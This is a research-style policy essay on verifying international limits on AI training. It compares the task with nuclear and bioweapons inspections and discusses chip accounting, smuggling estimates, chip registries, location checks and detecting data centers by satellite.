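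The IAEA lost its record of Iran's centrifuge production in stages. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal in 2018. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019 and reduced the agency's access in 2021. In June 2022, Iran removed all the surveillance equipment the agency had installed under the deal. The IAEA (2025) reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about the production and stock of centrifuges, rotors and bellows, and would not be able to restore it.

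The seals and cameras did not fail here. Other governments knew at once that Iran had decided to remove the cameras and could decide how to respond, but they lost any reliable count of the machines Iran made afterwards. A party that wants to hide chips might prefer to end monitoring openly, with a political excuse, and use the gap that follows.

Inspectors had been visiting Iranian facilities almost daily until June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. They have not returned to the bombed sites, and a second war began in February 2026. In June 2026, the Institute for Science and International Security (2026), an American research group, noted that the IAEA could report nothing on the state of Iran's centrifuges. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’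 towards inspections*. A confidential IAEA report of 13 November 2026 gave no location for 440.9 kilograms of uranium close to bomb grade or for 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

Inspectors also cannot account for a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began first. About 17 months later, the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. The material, the machines and the site are therefore all unaccounted for. If they are intact, this combination would shorten activation the most.

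Iran now argues that it need not accept full monitoring while under threat of attack, and it accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' authority as cover for the strikes. The episode is a problem for the theory of Hendrycks and colleagues, in which states deter one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects. An attack on declared data centers might destroy many chips, but it could also end inspections and leave the attacker unsure where the surviving chips had gone.

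### Factories kept ready for war

A state can also prepare a breakout without storing any weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union co-sponsored the treaty while secretly expanding its own biological weapons program. The program included mobilization plants, which kept equipment and trained staff ready to begin mass production when the government expected war.

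The plant at Stepnogorsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, dates from the early 1980s and stood beside a civilian factory. Its former director, Kanatjan Alibekov, later known as Ken Alibek, said it could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax agent within a year of an order to mobilize. The evidence for that figure is largely his own account, although American specialists who visited in the 1990s found very large-scale production equipment.

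Western intelligence agencies had suspected Soviet sites for years, especially after an anthrax outbreak near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but they could not establish what happened inside. The decisive information came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a research institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in 1989, and from Alibekov, who left for the United States in 1992. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program that year. By then it had breached the convention for about 17 years, and outsiders had understood its size for only the last three.

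The convention had no inspectors, which partly explains this delay. But even inspectors would have struggled, because a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Daley draws on the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who contrast biotechnology with missile silos, which are easy to see and have no civilian purpose. He places large AI clusters between the two, because they are easy to see but can do permitted and forbidden work on the same machines.

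That placement fits a running cluster. An idle cluster, or a declared one with a forbidden project ready to load, is closer to Stepnogorsk, because the evidence of intent is in plans, staff and software. Defectors can supply this evidence, but nobody can plan when they will come forward. The United States currently offers $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear work, which suggests how much a government will pay when its other sources have run out.

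### Iraq and the search for undeclared sites

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The treaty required Iraq to declare its nuclear material and let the IAEA check it. Inspectors regularly visited the declared parts of the Tuwaitha research center, near Baghdad, and reported nothing wrong. During the 1980s, Iraq built a large secret program to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha.

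Inspectors discovered the program after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to accept much more intrusive inspections. A defector and satellite images led them to enrichment equipment that Iraqi soldiers were trying to drive away on trucks. Another part stayed hidden until August 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel defected. Iraq then admitted that in 1990 it had started a crash effort to build a bomb from the uranium in its declared reactor fuel, which the IAEA was inspecting.

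Iraq had prepared both a secret route to a weapon and a quick way to misuse what it had declared. A party to an AI agreement could likewise hide some chips and plan to switch its declared chips suddenly to prohibited uses.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviews how inspectors performed under three groups of nuclear agreements. He finds that the original inspection system for the Non-Proliferation Treaty repeatedly missed undeclared facilities because it concentrated on declared ones. In every case he knows of, the country gave up the program or others discovered it before it produced a weapon. Iraq came close enough to a weapon that governments greatly strengthened the rules.

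In 1997 the IAEA approved the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that each state can choose whether to accept. It requires a state to declare more of its nuclear activities, including places that hold no nuclear material, and lets inspectors visit almost any location to resolve a question. Inspectors can wipe surfaces and analyze the dust for particles of uranium or plutonium. They still need a reason to choose one building over another, and Baker notes that this often comes from national intelligence agencies, which decide when to share tips.

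Declarations are useful even when they are false, according to Baker, because a detailed lie is easier to disprove than a vague one. If a country reports how many missiles it keeps at each base, inspectors can expose a false count by visiting a single base, whereas they can check a national total only if they know about most of the bases. The IAEA noticed such a contradiction in Syria, which said it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiation rooms, while the shipping papers listed the use as acid filtration. Syria had also stopped the deliveries after a building was destroyed where, the agency concluded, it had very likely been constructing a secret reactor.

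### Deadlines based on conversion time

The IAEA decides how often to inspect based on how quickly a state could turn missing nuclear material into a bomb. It defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material with which it cannot rule out that a state could make one nuclear explosive. It then estimates the "conversion time", the time a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts, and aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity within about that time (the "timeliness goal").

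| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks in most other forms | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks in most other forms | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

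These IAEA estimates already assume pre-staging, meaning that the state has built and tested its conversion facilities and made every part of the bomb except the nuclear material. Even so, the IAEA's goals are a compromise, because a state that removed uranium metal the day after an inspection could have finished the metal parts two or three weeks before the next one.

A deadline also has no effect if a state refuses entry. The IAEA (2026) recorded that it reminded Iran at the end of July 2025 that the one-month check on the country's highly enriched uranium was overdue. By November 2026, the check was about 16 months late. The stock of 440.9 kilograms is enriched to as much as 60%, so it contains up to about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

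The same method can be tried on chips. Assume, as the IAEA would, that the violator already has a powered site. With the earlier figures for chip speed and utilization, and 20 days for installation, loading and serving, a run of 10^26 operations on *N* missing H100-equivalents gives a conversion time, in days, of about

*T* = 20 + 2,900,000 / *N*

| Missing H100-equivalents | Conversion time |
|---|---|
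| 10,000 | 310 days |
| 30,000 | 117 days |
| 100,000 | 49 days |
| 300,000 | 30 days |

Half as many chips can usually finish the same run in about twice the time. Uranium and plutonium don't allow this trade-off, since four kilograms of plutonium won't make a bomb in twice the time that eight would take. Chips therefore have no natural significant quantity, and negotiators would have to choose the size of theft to detect and the deadline for detecting it together. If inspectors visited every 90 days, the largest theft they could be sure of noticing before the run ended would be 2,900,000 / (90 − 20), or about 41,000 chips. Monthly visits would raise this to about 290,000. In practice the safe numbers are lower, because inspectors need time to confirm a loss and governments need time to react.

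They would also have to lower the number as algorithms improve. If the computation needed halves every year, as in the earlier example, the number would fall from 41,000 chips to about 10,000 after two years. The IAEA has kept its quantities the same for decades because the physics of a nuclear explosion does not change.

The choice of 10^26 operations is also a policy judgment. Daley recalls that in 1963, during negotiations on a complete ban on nuclear tests, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, not a finding from seismology. The two sides settled on a treaty that left out underground tests, which were the tests that needed inspections. States that disagreed about how dangerous a model is would probably also disagree about how many chips make up a significant quantity.

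The method does not work for stored weights. Because a violator who has them needs no training run, the conversion time is 20 days or less, however many chips are missing. If one copy of a model is dangerous, the significant quantity falls to 16 chips, the number needed to run it. No inspection schedule is fast enough for that, and the deadlines could only limit how many copies a violator runs.

### Why chips are harder to track than uranium

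Baker says the IAEA concentrates on uranium and plutonium because obtaining them is the hardest part of making a bomb, and because they are rare and radioactive, which makes them unusually easy to track. Advanced chips are a similar bottleneck for a country that can't make its own, but they aren't as easy to track. Manufacturers produce them by the million for ordinary customers, and a chip leaves no particles for inspectors to find months after it has been moved.

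The large civilian market also means that inspectors would need a more accurate count of chips than they needed of tanks. One hundred thousand H100-equivalents is less than 1% of the world's 15 million. The CFE treaty could tolerate the Soviet discrepancy in 1991, which the corrected estimate put at about 2% of earlier holdings, because a few thousand tanks would not have decided a war in Europe. A worldwide chip count with the same error could miss 300,000 chips, enough to complete the run in the table in 10 days once installed. The problem is smaller for a country with few chips, where 100,000 missing chips would be a large share of the total.

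Chips are easier to verify than nuclear material in one respect, because inspectors can count them. Much nuclear material is powder, liquid or gas, and a plant that processes tonnes of it each year can't measure it precisely enough to rule out small losses. Each chip is a separate object and can carry a serial number, as missiles did under New START. Inspectors could count chips exactly in every place they can enter.

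The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections good enough to reassure one side often reveal the other side's weaknesses, which could be exploited in a war. Daley applies this argument to AI. A monitor who knows a country's chip inventories, network layout and utilization also learns how fast it can mobilize computing power. A state that is complying might therefore still refuse entry to a warehouse, so a refusal would be weaker evidence of cheating than it seems.

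Baker nevertheless concludes that, with preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying rules on large training runs would be no worse than ones that nuclear negotiators managed. That preparation means developing affordable ways to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets, and setting up a modest initial system that governments could expand quickly. Every strong nuclear system he studied grew out of a weaker one, which supports starting small. But several of those expansions followed failures such as the one in Iraq, whose nuclear program was discovered before it produced a weapon, partly because enriching uranium took years. A failure in AI verification might become known only after a trained model was in use.

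### Successes that nobody sees

Baker finds that the strongest system of each type has no known major failure and has detected every known attempt at a serious violation. He counts at most a few such attempts.

That record is weak evidence of how often cheating succeeds. Suppose inspectors have caught three violators. The public record would look the same whether there were three in total or thirty. Studying the known cases more carefully can't show which is true, because the violators who escaped detection aren't among them.

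Some hidden programs become public for reasons unrelated to detection. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and revealed the weapons only in 1993. Building them did not violate the treaty, which South Africa had not yet joined. Other governments strongly suspected the program, but the full account came from South Africa's president. The Soviet biological program and Iraq's crash effort became known largely because individuals chose to defect. These cases show that a state can conceal preparations for ten years or more. The recorded durations are biased downwards because they exclude programs that are still secret.

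The nuclear record is somewhat reassuring. A country that acquires nuclear weapons usually wants others to know, for deterrence, and often tests one, which sensors can detect. If many parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty had cheated successfully, at least a few would probably have shown it by now. A secret AI system is less likely to come to light this way, because its owner could use it for years in research, intelligence or cyber operations without revealing it.

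## What production, sales and smuggling records reveal about missing chips

A chip in a crate draws no power and gives off no heat, so the satellites and electricity records that can expose a running data center can't reveal it. Inspectors have to infer that it exists from manufacturing and sales records. They have some chance of doing so because only a few factories in the world could have made it.

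### From wafer to buyer

An AI chip starts as a pattern on a silicon wafer, a disc 30 centimeters across. A factory cuts the wafer into dies, the bare pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. Other factories make high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the die fast enough to keep it busy. A packaging plant joins dies and memory into a finished chip, and a server maker mounts several of these in one machine.

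Few companies control these steps, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic dies and dominates packaging. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest patterns.

| Stage | Record it leaves | What the record can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | Wafers started and working dies per wafer | Working dies that someone writes off as defective |
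| Memory | Stacks delivered to each packaging plant | Stacks bought early and stored |
| Packaging | Serial numbers and test results of finished chips | Work at a plant that nobody monitors |
| Servers | Which chips went into which machine, and shipping papers | Chips that someone later removes |
| First buyer | Invoices, export licenses and customs entries | Resale, or a buyer that exists only on paper |

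Each record can be checked against the others. An H100 needs five stacks of memory. If a packaging plant reports one million finished H100s, but the memory makers report sending it 5.5 million stacks, enough for 1.1 million chips, then 500,000 stacks are unaccounted for. They may be in the stockroom or the scrap bin, where inspectors can count them. If they aren't there, the plant may have made 100,000 chips that it did not report. To hide those chips in the records, a cheater would need matching false entries at several companies in different countries.

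The records have to begin before the chip is finished. *The H20 Problem*, from the American think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), reports that the Chinese company Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million dies from TSMC. A register that listed only finished chips would have missed all of them. Huawei's Ascend 910C combines two dies, so two million would be enough for a million chips, or about 800,000 H100-equivalents if none were defective.

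Chips made in China are harder for outsiders to count because they pass through fewer foreign companies. The estimate cited earlier implies that China makes at most 1 to 1.5 million H100-equivalents a year. If outsiders underestimate that output by 7 to 10%, they miss about 100,000 H100-equivalents. Secret factories are a smaller worry, because Koopmanschap and Barten think factories for frontier AI chips are too large and complex to build secretly, and expect this to remain true for some years.

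### Working the balance

Inspectors can apply the same material balance to chips that the IAEA applied to centrifuges. Starting from the first AI chip ever made, the number missing is

*M* = *P* − *F* − *D*

where *P* is the number produced, *F* the number inspectors have found, and *D* the number destroyed or broken beyond repair.

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, which is more recent than the 15 million H100-equivalents used in earlier sections. A 1% error in the newer count is about 200,000 chips, twice the stock of 100,000 in the earlier example.

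Uncertainty about broken chips makes the estimate of missing chips even less certain. Suppose that inspectors estimate production at 20.2 million chips, to within 1%, and find exactly 19 million. Owners report that they have scrapped another million, a figure the inspectors trust to within 10%. That leaves 200,000 chips missing. If the two errors are independent, the combined error is √(202,000² + 100,000²), or about 225,000, so the true number missing could easily be zero or 400,000. To detect 100,000 missing chips with reasonable confidence, inspectors would need a combined error of no more than about 50,000, which is 0.25% of all the chips in the world.

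A list of serial numbers would help much more than a better estimate of the total. Inspectors could cross off the chips they had seen, then question the manufacturer and first buyer of each one left. If owners had to hand over dead chips before taking them off the list, *D* would also be a count rather than an estimate. Chips that a factory never recorded would still not show up as missing.

A similar calculation is possible for Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, according to press reports quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nvidia cataloged Megaspeed equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips. That leaves about 50,000 chips unaccounted for, but the gap doesn't establish where they went, or even that anyone did anything wrong. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached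 China. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that traces illicit trade through public records, investigated Megaspeed's ownership and found a network of owners who may have ties to China.

### Chips made before the agreement

If an agreement put every new chip into a monitored facility, a hidden stock could not grow. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that inspectors would then need to search only for chips that existed when the agreement began. Those are the hardest to trace, because nobody kept records for that purpose. A chipmaker knows who first bought a chip, but that buyer may have resold it, moved it to another country or gone out of business.

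Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips, or 78%, to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China without naming a company. The rest belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, which would leave about a million untraced. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

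That limit is less firm than it looks, because a hidden stock could come from the 15.7 million chips with a known owner as well as from the 4.5 million without one. A company known to own a million chips may not have all of them in its data centers, and a government could ask a well-known company to set some aside. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house about three million chips, or 15% of the world's total, although it looked only for large sites.

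Chips are easier to account for because most computing capacity is recent. If world capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, about 62% of it at any time is less than a year old, and about 85% is less than two years old. Companies still have the invoices for these chips, and most of the staff who ordered them still work there. A register of new chips that started two years before an agreement would cover most of what inspectors needed to find, even without the history of older chips.

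### What smuggling shows

American export controls are the closest thing to a real test of how many chips people can move without a government noticing. Since 2022, the United States has required a license to export the most powerful AI chips and has refused licenses for China by default, as C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) explains. Anyone who moves these chips to China without a license has to hide the shipment from American officials.

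Epoch AI combined two calculations to estimate that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity and a third of China's.

One estimate, by Epoch AI, starts with chips reportedly diverted from legal sales channels. It draws on indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 that together allege the diversion of about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly 90% of that capacity comes from two cases. One involves Megaspeed, and in the other, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting equipment worth $2.5 billion. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of all diversion has become public, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). That assumption alone would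 imply a total of about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, but the median estimate is 530,000 because Epoch AI also assumes that some allegations are wrong and that some of the chips never reached China.

The other calculation, for 2024, multiplies the number of vendors in China, probably between 38 and 150, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, between 204 and 12,000. It assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through vendors whom journalists could find, and scales up the result to cover the rest. The median estimate is 700,000 chips.

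Epoch AI combines the two estimates by averaging simulated results, and acknowledges that this narrows the interval. The combined estimate's lower end, 290,000, is higher than that of either calculation (180,000 and 230,000). The narrowing would be justified if the two estimates were likely to be wrong for different reasons, but they share some evidence, so the real uncertainty is probably wider than the published interval. Several of the same smugglers appear in both data sets, and a Financial Times investigation of the resale market may describe some of the same servers as the Supermicro indictment.

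Estimates of smuggling depend most on the assumed detection rate. Epoch AI uses a range of 10% to 80%, although a note in the same study gives the upper end as 60%. The same evidence implies eight times as much smuggling at a detection rate of 10% as at 80%. Officials may know more than the public, since the US Commerce Department held up shipments to the buyer in the Supermicro case long before the indictment.

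Other estimates are similar. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. This agreement is weak confirmation, because the ChinaTalk estimate started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI based its model of the resale market on the same CNAS work. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) also gives reasons to expect large-scale smuggling, whatever the exact number. China has a long history of smuggling American technology, penalties have been rare, and American chips are better and more plentiful than those Chinese buyers can get legally.

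Trade records on their own reveal much less. C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. At the Supermicro case's price of roughly $18,000 per H100-equivalent, that would buy fewer than 800 H100-equivalents. The shipments are good evidence of smuggling routes but weak evidence of how many chips were smuggled in total.

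These numbers don't measure how many chips are hidden from everyone. Selling smuggled chips is legal in China, so vendors there advertise, and most of their customers presumably want the chips for immediate use. If China joined an agreement, it could declare these chips. But these cases mostly involved dealers who had to find customers, and a government that bought chips for its own reserve would leave fewer traces.

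Idle chips might also show up as a gap between the number a country owns and the number it needs for its known activities. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the first number and finds it so uncertain that it urges the US government to make cloud companies identify their customers. A companion ChinaTalk analysis estimates demand, assigning, for example, 30,000 H100-equivalents to the recommendation systems of Chinese apps and shops and 45,000 to a category that includes surveillance, industry and work related to the military. Its author has the least confidence in the latter figure, because military AI leaves "essentially no public trace". If 660,000 H100-equivalents are a third of China's total, the total is about two million, and a hidden stock of 100,000 would be 5% of it, which is much smaller than the errors in both estimates.

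### Stockpiles with an innocent explanation

Even an accurate list of missing or idle chips would include many bought for ordinary commercial reasons. News of American plans to restrict high-bandwidth memory leaked nearly six months before the rule took effect in December 2024. Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply, according to IFP. Negotiations on an AI agreement would probably give buyers even more warning.

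CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* describes how the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, which founded the AI company DeepSeek, also built up a stock of chips early. An inspector who compared that stock with the needs of an ordinary investment firm would have found it suspicious. The chips later helped make DeepSeek one of China's leading AI developers.

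Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect that a company whose power connection comes late may also have to leave chips in a warehouse. Its records would then show that it had bought far more chips than it could run. Prosecutors saw the same pattern in the Supermicro case. They say the buyer ordered more servers than it could store or use, and they allege that brokers were sending most of them on to China.

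An inspector could tell these situations apart by asking to see the chips. A company with a delayed grid connection can show them in its warehouse, but a front company that has passed them on can't. The inspector still couldn't tell why an owner has kept its chips.

### How much a careful government could divert

Commercial smuggling is an imperfect guide to what a government could do if it planned carefully for a treaty. In *AI 2040*, a scenario by the research group AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and delay superintelligence until 2040. In a supplement on covert projects, the group tries to estimate directly what share of the world's AI computing capacity China could secretly have when the agreement begins.

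The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year in advance and does it competently, and that the United States competently carries out the scenario's policies. The median is about 0.5% of world capacity, with an 80% interval from 0.1% to 1.4%. China counts as successful as long as the United States has no unambiguous evidence of a violation, even if American officials strongly suspect one.

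Of today's 20.2 million chips, 0.5% is about 100,000, with an interval from 20,000 to 280,000. In the scenario, which is set later, the median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which implies a world total of roughly 300 million. By the formula in the previous section, 1.5 million H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about two days once installed.

The supplement treats acquiring the chips and keeping them secret as separate problems, so its figure of 1.5 million H100-equivalents that a covert project could obtain does not account for the chance of discovery. In the version of the scenario in which China cheats, its secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, or 0.25% of the 200 million worldwide.

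A year is long enough for this because production is growing so fast. If 62% of the world's capacity is less than a year old, a party that wants 0.5% of the total needs to divert only about 0.8% of that year's production, or about one chip in 120.

The smuggling estimate is six times as high, at 3% of world capacity. This is partly because smugglers had two years, faced weak enforcement, and did not have to keep the chips secret after delivery. The AI Futures Project assumes American enforcement will improve considerably before an agreement. If it does not, the share China could divert might be closer to 3%.

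The team describes its estimate as very uncertain. Its members had different intuitions while writing, and they list covert projects among the topics that most need further research. One member thinks the United States could divert a similar share, though the team has studied that case less closely. The same member adds that neither government may be likely to try. There is no known covert project to compare the estimate with, so it is best read as the informed judgment of a few people.

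Its importance also depends on how much declared computing there is. In a discussion of the scenario, one of its authors argued that a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage in a world full of monitored data centers. If governments had instead dismantled the chip industry, the same project could improve its algorithms for years and overtake everyone else. A critic replied that chips probably break after about five years of use, so a project that couldn't replace them would gradually lose computing power. Chips kept unused in storage avoid most of that wear.

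### Registries and location checks

A chip registry would give inspectors the list they need for the balance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit training and verify the limits by tracking chips. The coalition would monitor clusters as small as the equivalent of 16 H100s, which could run one copy of the trillion-weight model in the earlier example. If a balance left 200,000 chips unexplained, they could fill 12,500 such clusters. Seven of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a registry of chip locations.

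Inspectors could test a registry by sampling. Suppose a party has declared all its chips but secretly moved 0.5% of them elsewhere. If inspectors pick 600 chips at random and ask to see each one, their chance of picking at least one missing chip is 1 − 0.995^600, or about 95%. Some chips would be absent because of clerical mistakes, so one missing chip would start an inquiry but wouldn't by itself prove cheating. Sampling can't reveal chips that were never registered, so inspectors still need the production records to find those.

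No international registry of this kind exists. Governments currently have export licenses, customs data and the records of private companies. Sellers also make some checks. A broker quoted in reports that Epoch AI collected said a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was so large that Nvidia had to send staff to confirm the installation. Such a visit establishes where the chips are that day. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require a way to check the location of exported AI chips. Its supporters were still urging Congress to pass it in 2026.

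A server at a known place can check a chip's location by timing its reply to a message. The server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. The owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster. A chip that answers a server in Singapore quickly enough can't be in Beijing. The method needs no site visit and reveals only a rough location. It fails if someone extracts the secret key, because another device near the server could then answer in the chip's place.

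Stored chips don't report, but a chip may also fail to report because it is broken, in transit, waiting for power, or running on a network that its owner has cut off from the internet for security. Suppose that 3% of the world's 20.2 million chips, or about 606,000, fail to report each month for reasons like these. If someone is hiding another 100,000, only 14% of the chips that fail to report are hidden, and the reports don't show which ones.

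An agreement could deal with this by requiring the owner of a chip that has been silent for a set period to show it to an inspector or accept that it counts as missing. A license that expires unless renewed would go further, because a hidden chip would eventually stop working. Neither rule would do much about older chips that lack the necessary hardware or whose current owner is unknown.

### Money and people

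Buying 100,000 H100-equivalents leaves financial records. At the manufacturer's prices in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, they would cost $1.5 billion to $1.8 billion. Epoch AI notes that resale prices can be 1.5 to 2 times as high, so the chips could cost $2.3 billion to $3.6 billion on the black market. Banks and tax authorities can look for companies that spend such sums without matching revenue, or that suddenly begin to trade in servers. C4ADS found restricted chips in multimillion-dollar contracts that Chinese institutions had placed through companies without the proper credentials. Most of these institutions had ties to the Chinese government or defense industry.

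Tracing payments works best against private smugglers who use international banks. A government can pay through its own banks, spread purchases over several state companies, or buy chips made at home, which sends little money across a border. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include financial intelligence. That seems too few, because payment records are one of the few sources that can reveal a purchase years after the chips went into storage.

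Much of what the public knows about chip smuggling has come from people who took part in it. Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS report on DeepSeek, told a congressional committee in April 2025 that journalists had uncovered smuggling networks by interviewing participants. He knew of no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, when the United States tightened its controls. Dealers talk to reporters partly because they want customers and break no Chinese law. People who work on a state secret aren't looking for customers, and they risk prison if they talk.

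Whistleblower protection could change that to some extent, and five of the eight proposals include it. Its value depends on how many people know the secret. Suppose each of them has a 1% chance per year of telling an outsider. The chance that at least one talks within three years is 1 − 0.99^150, or about 78%, if 50 people know, and about 26% if 10 do. These numbers are illustrative, and real decisions to talk are not independent, since a harsh security service discourages everyone at once.

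A working data center needs engineers, technicians and users, but a warehouse of crated chips needs little more than guards, who may not know what is in the crates. More people are involved while the chips are being bought and shipped, so that is the best time to find a human source. One critic of *AI 2040* guessed that espionage would have a more than 70% chance of exposing a covert project, but gave no calculation and was considering an active project rather than stored chips. IFP has recommended that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without other countries' cooperation. For chips in storage, that would mean recruiting sources among suppliers, shippers and buyers before the crates disappear from the records.

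## What satellites and power records can find

Chips become much easier to find once their owner needs to run them. A site for 100,000 H100-equivalents draws about 100 megawatts, nearly all of which turns into heat that the owner has to remove. The transformers and cooling machines are large and usually stand outdoors. Most of them have to be in place before the chips can run, so a site prepared for rapid activation may be visible while it is still empty.

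### What a data center looks like from above

Cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. The cooling equipment appears as rows of boxes with fans on top, on the roof or beside the building. The generators form a line of plainer boxes along a wall. The substation is usually an open lot with steel frames and transformers, although in China it is often inside a building. Analysts need images with pixels of 50 centimeters or less to recognize these features, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have ten-meter pixels, which are small enough to show cleared land and new buildings.

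Cooling equipment is the most informative of the three because it also indicates how much computing a site can support. Epoch AI estimates the power available to the computing equipment as

computing power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

where the overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. Analysts estimate the capacity of each unit from its type, its size and the number and width of its fans, using the specifications of hundreds of products. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow listed in a permit works out at about 212.

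Most estimates are less exact. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The model's results were between 77% and 118% of the other figures available for comparison, but Epoch AI had adjusted the model using those same comparisons, so the error at a new site could easily be larger. The method fails for some buildings, such as Amazon's standard data center, which has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as newer chips concentrate more heat in less space.

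| Sign | Present at a standby site | Present at a running site | What else looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared land, foundations, large halls | Yes | Yes | Warehouses and factories |
| Substation and power lines | Yes, unless the site makes its own power | Usually | Smelters and desalination plants |
| Backup generators | Usually | Usually | Other sites that need emergency power |
| Chillers or cooling towers | Yes, if activation is to be fast | Usually | Very large commercial buildings |
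| Waste heat | No | Yes | Many industrial processes |
| High, steady electricity use | No | Yes | Cryptocurrency mines, paper mills, chip factories |

Satellites are best at following construction. According to the Federation of American Scientists, workers usually clear the land, lay foundations, put up the steel frame, add the roof and walls, and then install cooling and substations. An unfinished building can reveal more than a finished one, because the foundations sometimes show where the rows of servers will go. Old images are easier to obtain than new ones, so analysts could study how a site was built even if its owner finished it before an agreement began.

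Images can also expose false statements about progress. Khazna announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures of its 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. A satellite image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", or wanted to look ahead of schedule. A state preparing a breakout would instead want to report a finished site as unfinished, and comparing its statements with satellite images would reveal that too.

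### Heat and electricity

Thermal images can distinguish a running site from a standby site, even when the two look identical in an ordinary photograph, because chips that run around the clock keep a building at a fairly constant temperature. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) rate both visual and infrared satellites as highly feasible and say they could be ready within a year. This rating is a judgment about readiness, not a measured success rate. They also say that visual images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers.

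Until recently, civilian thermal satellite images were too coarse for all but the largest sites. A pixel from the Landsat-8 satellite is 100 meters wide and covers 10,000 square meters, five times the area of a 10-megawatt data center. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, has pixels 3.5 meters wide, so about 160 of them would cover the same building. The Federation of American Scientists expects useful detail at that resolution but still lists thermal imaging of data centers as a subject for future research. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to establish when a site is operating, but this is hard to do in a country that doesn't allow the flights.

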